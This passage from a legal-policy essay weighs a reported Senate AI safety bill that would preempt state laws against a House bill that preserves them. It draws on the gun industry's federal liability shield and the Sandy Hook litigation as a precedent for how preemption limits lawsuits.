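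The Senate draft from September is a more serious threat to state laws. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, describes negotiations among Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require the most advanced developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of an unsafe model, though the developer could challenge that decision in court. In return, the bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators hadn't published a text and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

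That could be a good exchange for someone who trusts federal regulators. No state can now block Corvid from releasing a dangerous model by refusing to approve it, and fines after a catastrophe come too late. But the draft would give that decision to federal officials and remove the state enforcers who could act if those officials were captured. Much depends on whether victims could sue over a breach of the new federal duty and whether ordinary negligence suits would survive. A bill that overrode only state testing rules would weaken the liability backstop far less than one that barred state lawsuits.

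Congress can also pass a federal law that protects state laws. In July, Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version of the model chatbot bill (EPIC 2026). According to Fairplay, the bill would let users sue and would expressly preserve state laws and pending lawsuits.

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and Thune and Cruz will lose the positions that let them set the agenda, so a bill that only preempts state laws has poor prospects. But President Trump, who has made preemption a priority, could veto a bill that left state laws alone. Democrats who want strong federal rules may have to offer preemption in exchange, much as the Senate draft does. The election may have made this kind of bargain more likely.

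### The gun makers' shield

Congress has already protected the gun industry from suits under state law. Starting in 1998, more than thirty cities and counties sued gun makers, arguing that careless marketing and distribution supplied criminals with guns. The industry and its allies first persuaded more than thirty state legislatures to restrict such suits. Then, in 2005, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. The act applies in both state and federal courts, and it required judges to dismiss the cases already pending.

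The District of Columbia had a statute that made manufacturers of certain assault weapons strictly liable for injuries. In 2008 its highest court held that the federal act barred suits under that statute. New York City lost its case against the gun makers the same year. Without the federal act, the industry would have had to fight such claims in many different courts.

However, one of the act's exceptions allows a suit if a gun company knowingly broke a state or federal statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, and this caused the harm. The District's statute didn't qualify, because it made companies pay for injuries without forbidding them to do anything. If a federal AI act had a similar exception, the patients might still be able to sue Corvid for knowingly skipping a required test, but they couldn't sue under a law that simply made developers pay for all the harm their models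 cause.

The families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 used the exception to the federal liability shield. They argued that the maker of the killer's rifle had marketed it for violent attacks, in breach of Connecticut's Unfair Trade Practices Act, a little FTC Act from the 1970s that wasn't written with assault rifles in mind. The federal shield blocked claims under a statute written specifically for assault rifles, but Connecticut's Supreme Court let the families' claim proceed in 2019 by four votes to three. The manufacturer's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

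New York then passed a law in 2021 to fit the exception. It requires gun companies to take reasonable precautions against illegal sales and lets both officials and injured people sue. A federal appeals court rejected the industry's general challenge to it in July 2025, and by then about ten states had similar laws. Copying helped the states recover some of what Congress took away, but it took them twenty years, and each new case still has to fall within the exception. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously threw out Mexico's suit against American gun makers because it fell outside the exception.
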